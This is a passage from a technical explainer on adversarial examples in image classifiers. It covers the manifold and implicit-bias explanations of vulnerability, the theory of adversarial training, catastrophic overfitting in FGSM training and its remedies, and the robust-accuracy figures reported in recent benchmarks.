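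This explanation depends on the second boundary staying close to the shifted images. A flat boundary at the original height of the sheet would separate them just as well and be twice as far from them, but real photographs would lie exactly on it. Shamir and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a drawing and didn't measure where the second boundary lies. They don't think the explanation conflicts with non-robust features, which they associate with directions off the manifold.

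### Perturbations along and across the manifold

If the model is right, adversarial perturbations should point mostly away from the data manifold. To test this, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list. Changing each number slightly changes the rebuilt image in some direction, and together these directions span a flat approximation to the manifold near that image.

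They then split each PGD perturbation into a part along this flat surface and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the surface produced only 8% of the perturbation's effect on the scores for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet. In a second experiment, attacks restricted to perpendicular directions needed perturbations only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted attacks, whereas attacks restricted to directions along the surface needed perturbations roughly four to six times as long.

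These figures are weaker support than they seem, because an estimated manifold has so few dimensions that almost any perturbation would be nearly perpendicular to it. The table compares the results with those expected if the manifold's directions were unrelated to the network. The expected distances follow the √(d/m) rule for attacks within a random subspace, and the expected shares are m/d.

| Dataset | Manifold dimensions (m) / input dimensions (d) | Distance along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | Expected for a random subspace | Share of the effect along the manifold | Expected for a random subspace |
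|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times | 8% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times | 4% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times | 2% | 2% |

Only the CIFAR-10 network was harder to fool along the manifold than in a random subspace of the same size. Shamir and colleagues similarly compare the angles of the perturbations and also find a preference for off-manifold directions only on CIFAR-10. The experiments therefore show that networks are sensitive to directions the data hardly use, which is enough for adversarial examples to exist. But they don't establish the model's claim that training makes the score especially steep in those directions.

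The appearance of the perturbations is better evidence that the estimated directions are meaningful. The part along the manifold began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or colored a plane's runway blue, like the sea under a ship, while the part across the manifold looked like noise.

### How far to trust an estimated manifold

Nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, and the estimates are coarse compared with the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images were on average 7.88 from the originals in l2 distance, while the adversarial perturbations were about 0.30 long. The paper also gives a mean squared error that would imply a distance of about 0.55, still longer than the perturbations. The flat surface could still have roughly the right orientation, but the experiments don't check this.

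The number of dimensions is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues used 128 for CIFAR-10 and acknowledge that this may be too many. Salvatore and colleagues warn that their estimate of about 20 per class may be too low, because the number of images their method needs grows exponentially with the dimension. Overestimating the dimension means counting some off-manifold directions as natural variation, and underestimating it does the opposite.

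One way around the problem is to create data whose manifold is known. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. For a given letter and font, a few transformation settings determine every possible image, so they could search the manifold for the image nearest to any adversarial example. It was almost always the original image, which means that PGD had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. But with so few settings and 784 pixels, a random perturbation would also have left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

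### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The same experiment produced evidence that adversarial examples can lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues ran the gradient attack on the transformation settings instead of the pixels, so that every candidate was a genuine letter of the same class. The network misclassified some letters after a modest change in position or shape. These were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and they usually differed more from the original in their pixels. Gilmer and colleagues had already found on-manifold examples in their two-spheres problem.

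Stutz and colleagues reply that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, since they could turn up in the test set. As they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, but the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed. Training on more images thus seems to correct the boundary where the data lie without moving it farther from them in other directions.

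Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply differently to the spheres result, noting that the spheres are 499-dimensional surfaces in a 500-dimensional space, so each point has only one direction off the manifold. An image manifold with 20 or even 128 dimensions would have about 3,000 such directions at each point.

Both replies are reasonable, but calling on-manifold examples generalisation errors does not make them harmless. The network trained on the spheres was easy to attack although its error rate was too low to measure. Off-manifold directions explain why such short perturbations fool image networks, but a network can be vulnerable even without them.

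It is also hard to say how common on-manifold adversarial examples are for photographs, because the manifold has to be estimated. For a collection of faces, Stutz and colleagues had to estimate it with a generator, and most of the "on-manifold" faces it produced weren't realistic, so they may have been off the true manifold.

### Why training doesn't remove the tilt

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though no term in the loss favors them.

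Random initialization is one source of bias. The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space, these gradients can change the weights only within those 20 dimensions. In the other 3,052, each unit keeps its random initial weights unless a penalty such as weight decay shrinks them. These leftover weights don't affect the network's output on the training data, but an attacker can use them by moving an input in those dimensions.

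*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, which showed that two-layer ReLU networks trained on data confined to a subspace have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, by contrast, never tilted along directions in which the data didn't vary at all, because there was nothing there to fit. Real images are only roughly confined to a subspace, since they vary at least a little in most directions.

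### A large margin in weight space

Bias can also come from what training favours in the directions the data do use. Vardi and colleagues start from a known result about gradient flow. Once a two-layer ReLU network with a logistic or exponential loss classifies every training example correctly, the direction of its weight vector converges towards a solution of the conditions for an optimum of this problem:

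minimise ‖θ‖² over θ, subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here θ is the list of all the weights, N(x) is the network's output, and each label yᵢ is 1 or −1. Training therefore tends towards small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so the margin is large relative to the size of the weights.

For a linear classifier, the solution with the smallest weights is also the most robust, because an input with a score of 1 lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. For a network with hidden units, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the data.

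Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training inputs, each with the value √d in one position and zero everywhere else. The first half belong to class 1 and the rest to class −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, both give every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side:

- **The robust network** gives unit j the weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias (a constant added to the sum) of −1. The unit's sum is 1 on its own example and −1 on all the others, so it is firmly off for them. A perturbation shorter than √d/2 can't switch on any other unit, and it can't change the label.
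- **The fragile network** halves those weights and drops the bias. Unit j's sum is 1 on its own example and exactly 0 on the others, so the slightest push in the right direction switches it on.

An attacker can change the label of a class 1 example by adding 4/√d to each of the d/2 positions that belong to class −1. Each of those units then outputs 4/d, and together they lower the score by 2, from 1 to −1. The length of the perturbation is √(d/2) × 4/√d = 2√2, or about 2.8, whatever the dimension.

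With d = 10,000, each input has length 100. The robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50, while a perturbation of length 2.8 can make the fragile one fail. Yet the squared weights and biases, including the output weights, sum to about 20,000 for the robust network and 10,000 for the fragile one, so the fragile network has the better margin in weight space.

The theorem extends this to every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the conditions for an optimum. Under those conditions, each hidden unit's weights are a combination of the training inputs that activate it. Subtracting a small multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ from an example of class 1 therefore raises the input to every unit that pushes the output toward class −1, and to none that push it toward class 1. Many tiny changes add up, much as they do across pixels in FGSM.

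The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The network has two layers of weights and two classes to separate, and training continues until the loss approaches zero.
- The inputs all have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. If p is the largest inner product between two of them, in absolute value, there can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) examples.
- Each class contains at least a fixed share of the examples.
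- The guaranteed adversarial examples are for training inputs, not new ones.

An extension of the theorem applies the conditions on length, angle and number only to the examples with the smallest score on the correct side, so the rest of the dataset can be large and clustered. In experiments with random inputs, at least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the smallest, even with far more examples than the theorem allows. Increasing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 barely changed the length of the perturbation.

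The theorem doesn't explain boundary tilting. Its perturbation is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in directions in which the data vary. The theorem's inputs are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so they don't lie on a low-dimensional manifold that a perturbation could leave.

### When the bias favours robustness

Min and Vidal show how much the outcome depends on the activation function. In their problem, the data form K tight clusters whose centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the training labels give only the class, not the cluster.

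Two classifiers that are both accurate on ordinary data can differ greatly in how far an input must move before its label changes. In the first, the units' weights point along the average direction of each class. Near a cluster's centre the score is about 1, but it changes equally fast in all K cluster directions, so its gradient has length √K and a perturbation of length about 1/√K changes the label. In the second, the units' weights point at individual clusters, and a polynomial ReLU weakens a unit's response when the input is at a wide angle to its weights. Small movements towards other clusters then have little effect, and the input has to move about halfway to a cluster of the other class, a distance of √2/2, before the label changes. With 100 clusters, the two distances are about 0.1 and 0.71.

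The 2024 paper proves these distances for the two classifiers but only conjectures that training finds the first with ordinary ReLUs and the second with polynomial ReLUs. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust solutions with polynomial ReLUs on clustered data. Therefore, at least on simple data, gradient training does not always produce a network that is vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations.

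Even when the bias favours robustness, gradient descent may take a very long time to reach a robust boundary. In March 2026, Smorodinsky and colleagues studied perhaps the smallest possible case, a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. They proved that once the network classifies both points correctly, gradient descent converges to this boundary from almost every starting point, but the remaining gap after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln(t).

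The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like ln(t), where t is the number of training steps, because the loss and its gradient shrink as the weights grow. In simulations with a standard random start, the constant was at least 1 in more than 10% of successful runs. With a constant of 1, the fraction takes more than 10⁴³ steps to fall to 0.01.

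This doesn't make the network fragile, because with the same constant and the simulations' step size, the gap would shrink to about 0.1 after roughly 440,000 steps, leaving 90% of the best possible distance. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, but they haven't proved this.

The theorem by Vardi and colleagues also describes the end of a very long training run, so slow convergence limits what it can explain. To get close to that point in their experiments, they kept increasing the step size until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

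## Using attacks to train and improve defences

Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacks against it, is the main method for moving decision boundaries away from the data. The results depend heavily on which attack is used.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another. With θ for the list of all the weights, the problem is

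minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of max{ L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The inner maximisation is the attack with a fixed budget, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the inputs the attack finds. A low average worst-case loss would guarantee that few images can be misclassified within the budget. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. If the average worst-case loss were 0.069, the network could fail within the budget on at most 10% of images.

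In their CIFAR-10 experiments, with a budget of 8/255, one training step went as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, with a random start and seven steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Move the weights a short way against this gradient, and discard the attacked images.

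The attack starts from scratch each time an image reappears, because the weights have changed since. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a training step takes about eight times the usual computation.

### Why the gradient at the worst input is the right one

The third step treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, justifies this. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss at one image. If there is a single worst perturbation δ*, and the loss is smooth enough in the weights, then

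∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed

A small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss directly, and also indirectly by shifting the worst perturbation, δ*. The indirect effect is negligible because δ* already maximises the loss, so a small permitted shift in δ* hardly alters the loss.

A made-up loss θδ − δ²/2, with a single weight θ and perturbation δ, is highest at δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its derivative with respect to θ is θ. Differentiating the original loss with δ held fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the worst perturbation. If θ is 1 and the attack stops at δ = 0.5, the computed derivative is 0.5, which has the correct sign but is half the correct size.

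A poor attack can also stop training altogether. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one ReLU unit, max(θx, 0), trained with a squared loss to output zero. With θ = 1, an original input of 0 and a budget of 1, the worst input is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is 2 there, so training on that input would lower θ. But the loss has zero slope with respect to x at the original input, so a gradient attack that starts there never moves. The derivative with respect to θ is also zero there, so training leaves θ unchanged.

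*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD, because PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues make the weaker claim that, since a local maximum is the highest point in some smaller region around it, the training update lowers the worst-case loss within that region. The loss at other perturbations may rise.

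This can happen even with a perfect attack if two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose that lowering weight a by 0.1 reduces the loss at the first perturbation by 0.1 but raises it at the second by 0.1. If the gradient at the first perturbation involves only weight a, training on that perturbation alone raises the worst-case loss. Lowering weight b by 0.2 as well might reduce both losses, but finding that direction requires both gradients. Mądry and colleagues had argued that the gradient at any one worst input is enough, and *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this as a flaw in the theory. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

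### Why large budgets are harder to train for

The worst perturbation can also change abruptly when the weights barely change. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single weight θ, an input x of 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)), which is low when θx is far below zero. Without an attack, training keeps lowering θ.

With a budget of 0.6, the worst input is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when θ is negative. As θ falls past zero, the slope of the worst-case loss drops abruptly from 0.8 to 0.2. The slope is positive on both sides, so training still pushes θ in the right direction. With a budget of 1.2, the worst inputs are 2.2 and −0.2, and the slopes are 1.1 and −0.1. The worst-case loss then has its minimum at θ = 0, where the classifier gives every input the same output.

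Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget always has this result for linear classifiers. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, deep networks trained with larger budgets were slower to leave their starting point and still had large gradients at the end of training. Raising and lowering the budget in cycles helped. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks always predicted the same class after training against PGD, although ordinary training made them accurate.

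### What a network learns from a weak attack

FGSM needs only one extra pass, so it is an attractive substitute for PGD in training. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on a wide network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

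The network trained on FGSM examples did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, so the perturbations must have helped it identify the correct class. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can overfit. At smaller budgets, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

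### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks often goes well at first and then fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a case recorded in November 2026 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Within one pass through the training data, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, though it still resisted FGSM.

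Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints:

- accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%
- accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%
- the cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00

A weak multi-step attack, with three steps of 2/255, did not reveal the collapse, and measured accuracy under it rose to 86%. Images also failed at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and images with the smallest margins tended to fail first.

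In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined how the loss changes around an image. Early in FGSM training, the loss is nearly linear. Shortly before the collapse, the boundary starts to bend around both the original image and its FGSM example, and then a region of misclassified images opens between them. One of their networks, trained with a step of 8/255, was accurate against FGSM steps of 6/255 but much less accurate against steps of 2/255.

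A one-dimensional example shows why training doesn't correct this. Let t be the fraction of a full FGSM step, and suppose that the margin is

M(t) = 1 − 6t(1 − t)

The derivative at t = 0 is −6, so FGSM takes the full step and lands at t = 1, where the margin is 1 again. The network classifies that point correctly, so training on it doesn't expose an error. A PGD step a quarter as long lands at t = 0.25, where the margin is −0.125 and the network misclassifies the input.

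### Why the collapse starts and why it lasts

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes a feedback loop. Some FGSM steps lower the loss instead of raising it, which can happen only if the loss is far from linear. Training on these abnormal examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. The number of abnormal examples rose sharply when the collapse began, and a penalty that suppressed them prevented the collapse.

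*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares FGSM perturbations to a backdoor trigger, a pattern planted in training images that a network learns to associate with a label. This would explain why a network can be more accurate on FGSM examples than on unperturbed images. But the paper found that PGD perturbations within a class can be more alike than FGSM ones, so a consistent pattern alone doesn't cause catastrophic overfitting, which the paper attributes to the restricted directions of a single step.

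Pan asks why training doesn't undo the damage. Fast training methods often keep a running average of the weights, which changes slowly. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD while the accuracy of the current weights collapsed. Pan then interpolated in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the FGSM training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69–77%, so the gradient of the training loss barely moves the weights back towards the robust ones.

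That is a better explanation of why the collapse lasts than of why it starts. Pan's theory treats the drift as random noise with no preferred direction, but Pan concedes that in plain FGSM training the drift has a preferred direction and eventually shifts the average that way.

### Keeping the loss nearly linear

If the loss were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and Danskin's theorem would apply. Many remedies are designed to keep the loss close to linear during training, or at least to stop the network from adapting to one fixed step.

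The simplest remedy is to begin each FGSM step at a random point. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can prevent the collapse, but in Lin's experiments with a budget of 16/255, training with random starts still collapsed in the ninth pass through the data. A later method, N-FGSM, adds more noise than the budget allows, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026).

Other methods add a penalty to the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalises differences in direction between the input gradients at two points within the budget. If the loss is linear, the two gradients are identical and the penalty is zero. The extra gradient calculations take time. Teymourian and colleagues also argue that strong penalties of this kind often reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

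Their own measure, PertAlign, is the cosine similarity between the gradient that FGSM uses and the input gradient at the attacked image. It needs almost no extra computation, because the weight update already requires most of the computation for the second gradient. In one run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

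SORA, their training method, uses similar information to choose the step size. Let v be the slope of the loss along the step at the attacked image, divided by the slope at the start. If the slope changes at a constant rate, as it does for a quadratic loss, it reaches zero after a distance of

α₀ / (1 − v)

where α₀ is the distance over which the slope changed. If a quarter of the slope has gone, the loss peaks at four times that distance. SORA keeps a running average of v, uses the formula to set a maximum step, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum. The rule assumes that a quadratic describes the loss well and that one average suits every image.

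After each pass through the data, Pan's remedy tests the network with ten-step PGD and, if accuracy has fallen too far below its best value, resets the weights to their running average. It works with a method that also penalises differences between the scores for unaltered and attacked images, but it doesn't fix plain FGSM training. Half of that method's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, whereas none of four collapsed with it, and their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. On CIFAR-100 the combination reached 27.15%, 0.25 points above a multi-step method that needed about twice as much computation.

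### Penalties on curvature

Teymourian and colleagues cite several earlier methods that penalise the curvature of the loss during slower kinds of training. The reasoning uses the second-order version of the linear approximation behind FGSM. Let g be the gradient of the margin at x, and let λ be the largest curvature of the margin anywhere within an l2 distance ε. Then

M(x + δ) ≥ M(x) − ε‖g‖₂ − λε²/2

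The CIFAR-10 picture from the earlier example has a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 2.77. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the linear term can lower the margin to about 0.6. If λ is 4, curvature can lower it by at most another 0.5, so no adversarial example exists within the budget. If λ is 12, the lower bound on the margin is negative, so it doesn't rule out an adversarial example.

The guarantee holds only if curvature is limited throughout the permitted region, but a training penalty measures curvature at just a few points around the training images. A ReLU network has no curvature within each linear piece, so the penalty has to compare gradients at points some distance apart. Low curvature also doesn't help if the gradients are misleading, as they are on the staircase described earlier.

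### Enlarging the distance to the boundary

A fixed perturbation budget treats all images alike, although some are much closer to another class than others. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) instead increases each image's distance to the decision boundary directly. For every correctly classified image, the method searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, then uses the perturbed image to adjust the weights so that this distance grows. It ignores images whose distance already exceeds a chosen maximum, and trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way.

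Suppose the margin along the shortest path is 1 − 2t, so that the boundary is at t = 0.5. If an update raises the margin there by 0.1, the boundary moves out by 0.1 divided by the slope of 2, or 0.05, to t = 0.55. Ding and colleagues prove that the same reasoning works in many dimensions, where the gradient of the distance to the boundary with respect to the weights is a multiple of the gradient of the margin.

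The proof assumes that the smallest perturbation is unique and that the search has found it. The exact formula also needs smooth scores and a smooth norm, though a weaker version holds for ReLU networks. Real attacks overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, and an update at the wrong boundary point may not move the nearest one.

Their analysis also shows that adversarial training with a fixed budget raises a lower bound on an image's distance to the boundary if the budget is smaller than that distance. When the budget is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the boundary may not move away. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with individual distances matched the best networks trained with carefully chosen fixed budgets and was less sensitive to its settings.

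### The second derivative of activation functions

A network's curvature also depends on its activation functions. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from March 2026, tested three families of smooth functions with adjustable curvature. One is softplus,

σ(x) = ln(1 + e^(αx)) / α

which approaches the ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative is largest at x = 0, where it equals α/4.

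They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several kinds of adversarial training. Robust accuracy was highest when the activation function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best function reached 54.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.37% for ReLU. They trained only once in each setting, so small differences could be due to chance, but the same range did best with two architectures and three training methods.

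Yu and colleagues base their explanation on how the loss curves as the weights change. Functions in the best range gave the flattest loss, and earlier research links this kind of flatness to better performance on new data. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how sharply the loss bends as the image changes, which is the curvature discussed in the previous sections. They also measured flatness on networks with ordinary training, so the link to adversarial training is indirect.

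The range from 4 to 10 is meaningful only if training keeps the inputs to the units at a standard scale, as the normalisation layers in these networks do. Doubling α has exactly the same effect as multiplying a softplus unit's input by 2 and dividing its output by 2, so a network could double the maximum second derivative and still compute the same function. The maximum second derivative also doesn't fully determine how activation functions rank. ELU has a maximum of 1.0 and gave 43.11%, while Swish has a maximum of 0.5 and gave 48.08%.

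### Current robust accuracy and its cost

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, surveys 186 robust networks from RobustBench. The best one for CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 8/255, by Amini and colleagues, correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The survey's CIFAR-10 entries run only to 2024, so this record had stood on the leaderboard for about two years. Like any accuracy measured with an attack, the 75.28% is only an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under that budget.

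The survey also measures how much accuracy these networks lose on ordinary inputs. The table compares each network with the most accurate ordinary classifier for its dataset and with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture.

| Test | Networks | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Points below the best ordinary classifier | Points below a similar architecture |
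|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost in making a network robust, since the best ordinary classifiers often have better architectures or more training data. It is still rough, because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture rather than the same one. Among exact matches, the average loss ranges from 4 points on the l2 test to 14 on CIFAR-100. Only two of the networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

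### Can scale close the gap?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more data could take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss with

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms vanish as N and D grow, but E remains. Another part of the formula adjusts for the quality of the artificial images.

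The fit helped them train a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. It also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used to train their best network, so the prediction is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes the training methods of the time.

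They then checked whether people could classify the attacked images. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the 2,629 test images that the team's best network got wrong under AutoAttack. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

This is the source of the claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting an image as invalid unless two of the four labellers, or one confident labeller, gave the original label. This gave a lower figure of 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, most labellers saw the same wrong object as the network. People also misclassified some unaltered images, so the attack didn't cause every error.

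The network's answer for an invalid image may be right for what the picture now shows, but standard tests still count it as an error. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The predicted ceiling is close to the human score, but this is weak evidence for a limit at exactly 90%, because the human score comes from only three people and the images were made to fool one particular network.

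The record on this test is now 75.28%, only 1.6 points higher, and was set by a network with the same basic architecture. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied scale by testing 36 existing image models on visible changes such as noise, geometric masks and artistic styles, without using gradients. Models trained on ten times as much data failed on about 3 percentage points fewer images, and models ten times larger failed on about 13 points fewer. These are correlations across models that also differ in other ways, and they don't show how the models would perform against PGD.

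### Changes the training attack never made

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change that the training attack makes. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with an l∞ budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply at budgets only slightly larger, while their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined gradually.

The MNIST network's first layer had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so with a threshold at 0.5, for example, a change of 0.3 leaves almost every pixel on its original side. An l2 attack can get around this by changing fewer pixels by more. An l2 budget of 4.5 is enough to change 81 pixels by 0.5 each. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 takes a larger budget, 8.4, but moves almost none of them across the threshold.

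PGD failed to find adversarial examples for this network even within an l2 distance of 4.5, probably because the thresholds mask the gradients. An attack that uses only the network's decisions showed that the network was much less robust than the PGD results had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinarily trained one.

Robustness in one norm may guarantee little in another. A CIFAR-10 network that is perfectly robust within an l∞ budget of 8/255 is guaranteed to resist only l2 perturbations shorter than 8/255, or about 0.03. The usual l2 budget is 0.5, which is enough to change a single colour value by half its range. In practice, robustness carries over better than this worst case, but a score for one norm can still hide failures in another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports such failures after testing ten l∞-trained networks from RobustBench with attacks in three norms.

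Training on several norms at once gives broader protection, but usually less in each norm than training on that norm alone. It still protects only against small changes to pixel values. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric masks. The networks became more robust to masks with new shapes but not to masks in new colours. People given unlimited time classified more than 93% of masked photographs correctly, even with the strongest masks in the test.
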